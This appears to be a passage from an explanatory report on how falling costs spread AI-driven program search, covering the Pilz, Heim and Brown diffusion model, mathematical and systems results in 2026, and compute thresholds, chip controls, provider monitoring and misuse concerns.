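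### Why wider access need not close the gap

As costs fall, more people can reach a given level of ability, and the best-funded organizations can reach higher levels. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. In the paper's model, money buys computing at a rate set by the hardware, and algorithms turn that computing into performance. Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, so the same performance costs less and the same money buys more performance.

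For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Someone who spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a much better one.

An invented formula shows why the gap can persist:

Performance = log₁₀(efficiency × dollars spent)

With an efficiency of 1, a person who spends $100 gets a performance of 2, and a laboratory that spends $100 million gets 8. An ability that requires a performance of 4 costs $10,000, which is too much for the person. If efficiency rises 100-fold, the ability costs $100 and the person can afford it. The laboratory's performance also rises, to 10, so its lead is still 6.

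The lead shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. If performance above 8 doesn't help with a task, the laboratory gains nothing from the improvement, while the person still gains by moving from 2 to 4. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling and give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which was more than 99% accurate by the early 2000s.

The lead also widens because the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than everyone else and keep more of their improvements secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. If developers publish as little about future search systems, outsiders will have to reinvent them and are unlikely to have a copy within a week.

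Pilz and colleagues' formal model covers only the cost of training, but most people who run program searches rent or download an LLM that someone else trained. The paper treats renting and downloading as separate routes by which abilities spread. Both give users access much sooner than the formal model alone would predict, but leave them dependent on what developers choose to sell or release.

### How the argument fits the results of 2026

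In circle packing, a search that beats AlphaEvolve's score now costs about $2, which shows the access effect clearly. Performance is also near a ceiling, because the best packings of 26 circles are only about 0.005% better than AlphaEvolve's. That leaves very little room for a stronger model to improve the result, and small teams have caught up.

Progress on famous open problems was not limited in this way. Binder ranked problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with internal Claude models. OpenAI's August solutions to ten long-standing problems also came from a model that customers could not yet use.

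The results therefore support both halves of the argument, but spending on each search explains little of the difference. Binder estimates that the computing for a solution costs $110 on average, which many hobbyists could afford, but they lacked the model. The large investment had gone into training, where Pilz and colleagues expect the best-funded developers to pull ahead.

The evidence fits less well with their prediction that leaders will dominate contests in which only beating a rival counts, since even a slight advantage wins. Tables of mathematical records are close to such contests, yet other contributors to Packomania took eight of Sander's ten records within a month. The simplest explanation is that large laboratories weren't competing for those records.

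### Computer systems research

Program search is also useful outside mathematics, because a program can score a scheduling or load-balancing method by running it on recorded workloads. Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried program search on 11 problems in the summer of 2025, mostly with OpenEvolve. The reported searches took between 40 minutes and 12 hours. Each cost at most $5 to $20, and all 11 together cost at most $132.

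| Task | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running jobs with deadlines on spare cloud machines | Savings 7% higher on average than the best published method | 5 hours | up to $20 |
| Assigning AI models to GPUs | 18.5% cheaper than a published solution | 40 minutes | up to $5 |
| Reordering tables before a language model reads them | Similar reuse of stored text, 3.9 times faster | 1 hour | up to $7 |
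| Moving data between clouds | Matched the best published cost | 1 hour | up to $5 |
| Compressing a model's weights | Similar size, but 14.2% worse at predicting text | 12 hours | up to $20 |

Nine of the 11 searches beat the method they were compared with, though in some cases that was a simple baseline rather than the best known solution. The size of the gains is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues report a twofold speed-up for one load balancer in their results table but a fivefold one in the abstract.

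The search for a way to schedule jobs on spare cloud machines shows the kind of idea evolutionary search can find. These machines are cheap, but the provider can take them back at any time, and each restart on a new one causes a delay. When a job falls behind a steady schedule, the best published method takes any spare machine it can get, which can trap the job in a cycle of short sessions and restarts. The evolved program tracks how long spare machines have recently lasted. When they seem unreliable and there is time before the deadline, it waits for a better one.

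The search found this program on iteration 389 of 400. It used 30% of the workloads for feedback, and the final score came from the full set. If that set included the same 30%, the gain on new workloads could be somewhat smaller.

The costs exclude the researchers' preparation, which took a few hours to a few days per problem. In a survey of 31 doctoral students, designing and evaluating algorithms took about 42% of the time spent on a research project. Even if a search made both instantaneous, a project would take about 58% as long as before.

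Cheng and colleagues argue that checking is easy in this field because anyone can test, for example, whether a load balancer has scheduled every task. But someone still has to write such a test, and the evaluator in Oved and colleagues' transaction-scheduling task did not have one at first.

### Faster AI training and hardware

AlphaEvolve's most valuable results may be improvements to Google's own computing. Its scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also simplified a circuit in an upcoming AI chip and sped up an important piece of code for training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That code must therefore have taken up only about 5% of training time, so no speed-up there could have saved more than that.

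Outsiders can now make this kind of improvement too. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used an open-weight model, at about $500 per run, to produce GPU code for a programming competition. Their code took 2,198 microseconds on one type of Nvidia chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On a newer chip, the times were 1,161 and 1,371 microseconds, respectively.

Even with the same search tool, however, a large developer gains far more from the same percentage saving. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4, so a 1% saving there would have been worth up to $1 million. On a $10,000 training run, a 1% saving would be worth $100, less than the cost of many searches.

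Cheng and colleagues expect AI to improve the systems that run it, creating a feedback loop that accelerates progress. AlphaEvolve's published gains are modest evidence for this. Saving 1% of training time is tiny compared with a 13-fold annual fall in the price of a given score, and the published figures don't show how often Google can repeat such savings.

### Computing thresholds, chip controls and monitoring

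Governments that want to oversee powerful AI often focus on computing power, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialized chips. Pilz and colleagues support this approach for the most capable models, but it works much less well for the searches that people run with those models.

By a rough calculation, these searches use far less computation than training GPT-4 did. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six per token in training. A TTT-Discover run then needs roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, not counting the evaluator. Binder's average for solving an open problem is similar, at 2.7 × 10¹⁹. GPT-4 was the first model whose training passed 10²⁵ operations, which is as much as 500,000 TTT-Discover runs. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about a fifteenth of 10²⁵ operations,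 so a threshold set at the level of GPT-4's training would not cover any of these searches.

Chip controls can slow the training of new models but have little direct effect on searches, since Sander needed only a PC and an account with Anthropic. They could delay the next open-weight models, but people could still use the ones they had already downloaded. If controls had kept Chinese laboratories from releasing competitive models, Ergo would have been the best open-weight model available on December 3, and the gap would have been 177 days instead of 93. By this crude measure, the controls would have delayed the spread by about 12 weeks.

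Providers are more likely to detect large searches than small ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are and watch for suspicious activity. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem would be hard to overlook. Sander's 14 model calls in one night would look like ordinary programming, and a provider could identify their purpose only by reading the prompts. Providers can't monitor searches that use an open-weight model running on the user's computer at home.

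Controlling the spread therefore means controlling access to the model. Every open-weight record described here depended on a company's decision to publish a model's weights, and very few organizations can train such models. Pilz and colleagues recommend that developers share the most advanced weights only with responsible researchers, because publication is irreversible. Such a rule could limit how good outside searches become, but it would also limit harmless ones, since the model that improves a sphere packing could also be misused.

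### Who welcomes the spread and who worries about it

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues for openness in the introduction to Mozilla's report. One of his examples is a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has no commercial market. He argues that such groups need to own their tools instead of renting them. Mathematicians with unfashionable problems are in a similar position, and a downloaded model also lets others repeat the search years later.

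Cheng and colleagues expect a different benefit. If searches take over the design of algorithms, researchers can spend more time choosing problems and steering the work. That would favor people with good questions over people with large teams, provided they can afford the model.

Others doubt that open models will catch up. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects them to remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) adds that frontier companies are also cutting the price of any given level of performance, which weakens the main attraction of open models. Both arguments are about markets, but a mathematician can gain from cheaper searches whichever company wins.

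The main concern is that low costs also help people who want to do harm. Program search works wherever a computer can check whether a result succeeds, and that includes some attacks on software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. That work may not have used evolutionary search, but FrugalEvo's cheapest circle-packing run, which cost 55 cents, used the same model together with its Flash version.

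Pilz and colleagues argue that when a leading laboratory discovers a dangerous ability, there is time to prepare before it spreads more widely. Leading developers could use their stronger models to find and fix software flaws first. On current estimates of the open-weight gap, defenders would have between three and ten months. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not be enough in fields such as biotechnology, where even a better model might not find a defense against something a weaker model helped design.
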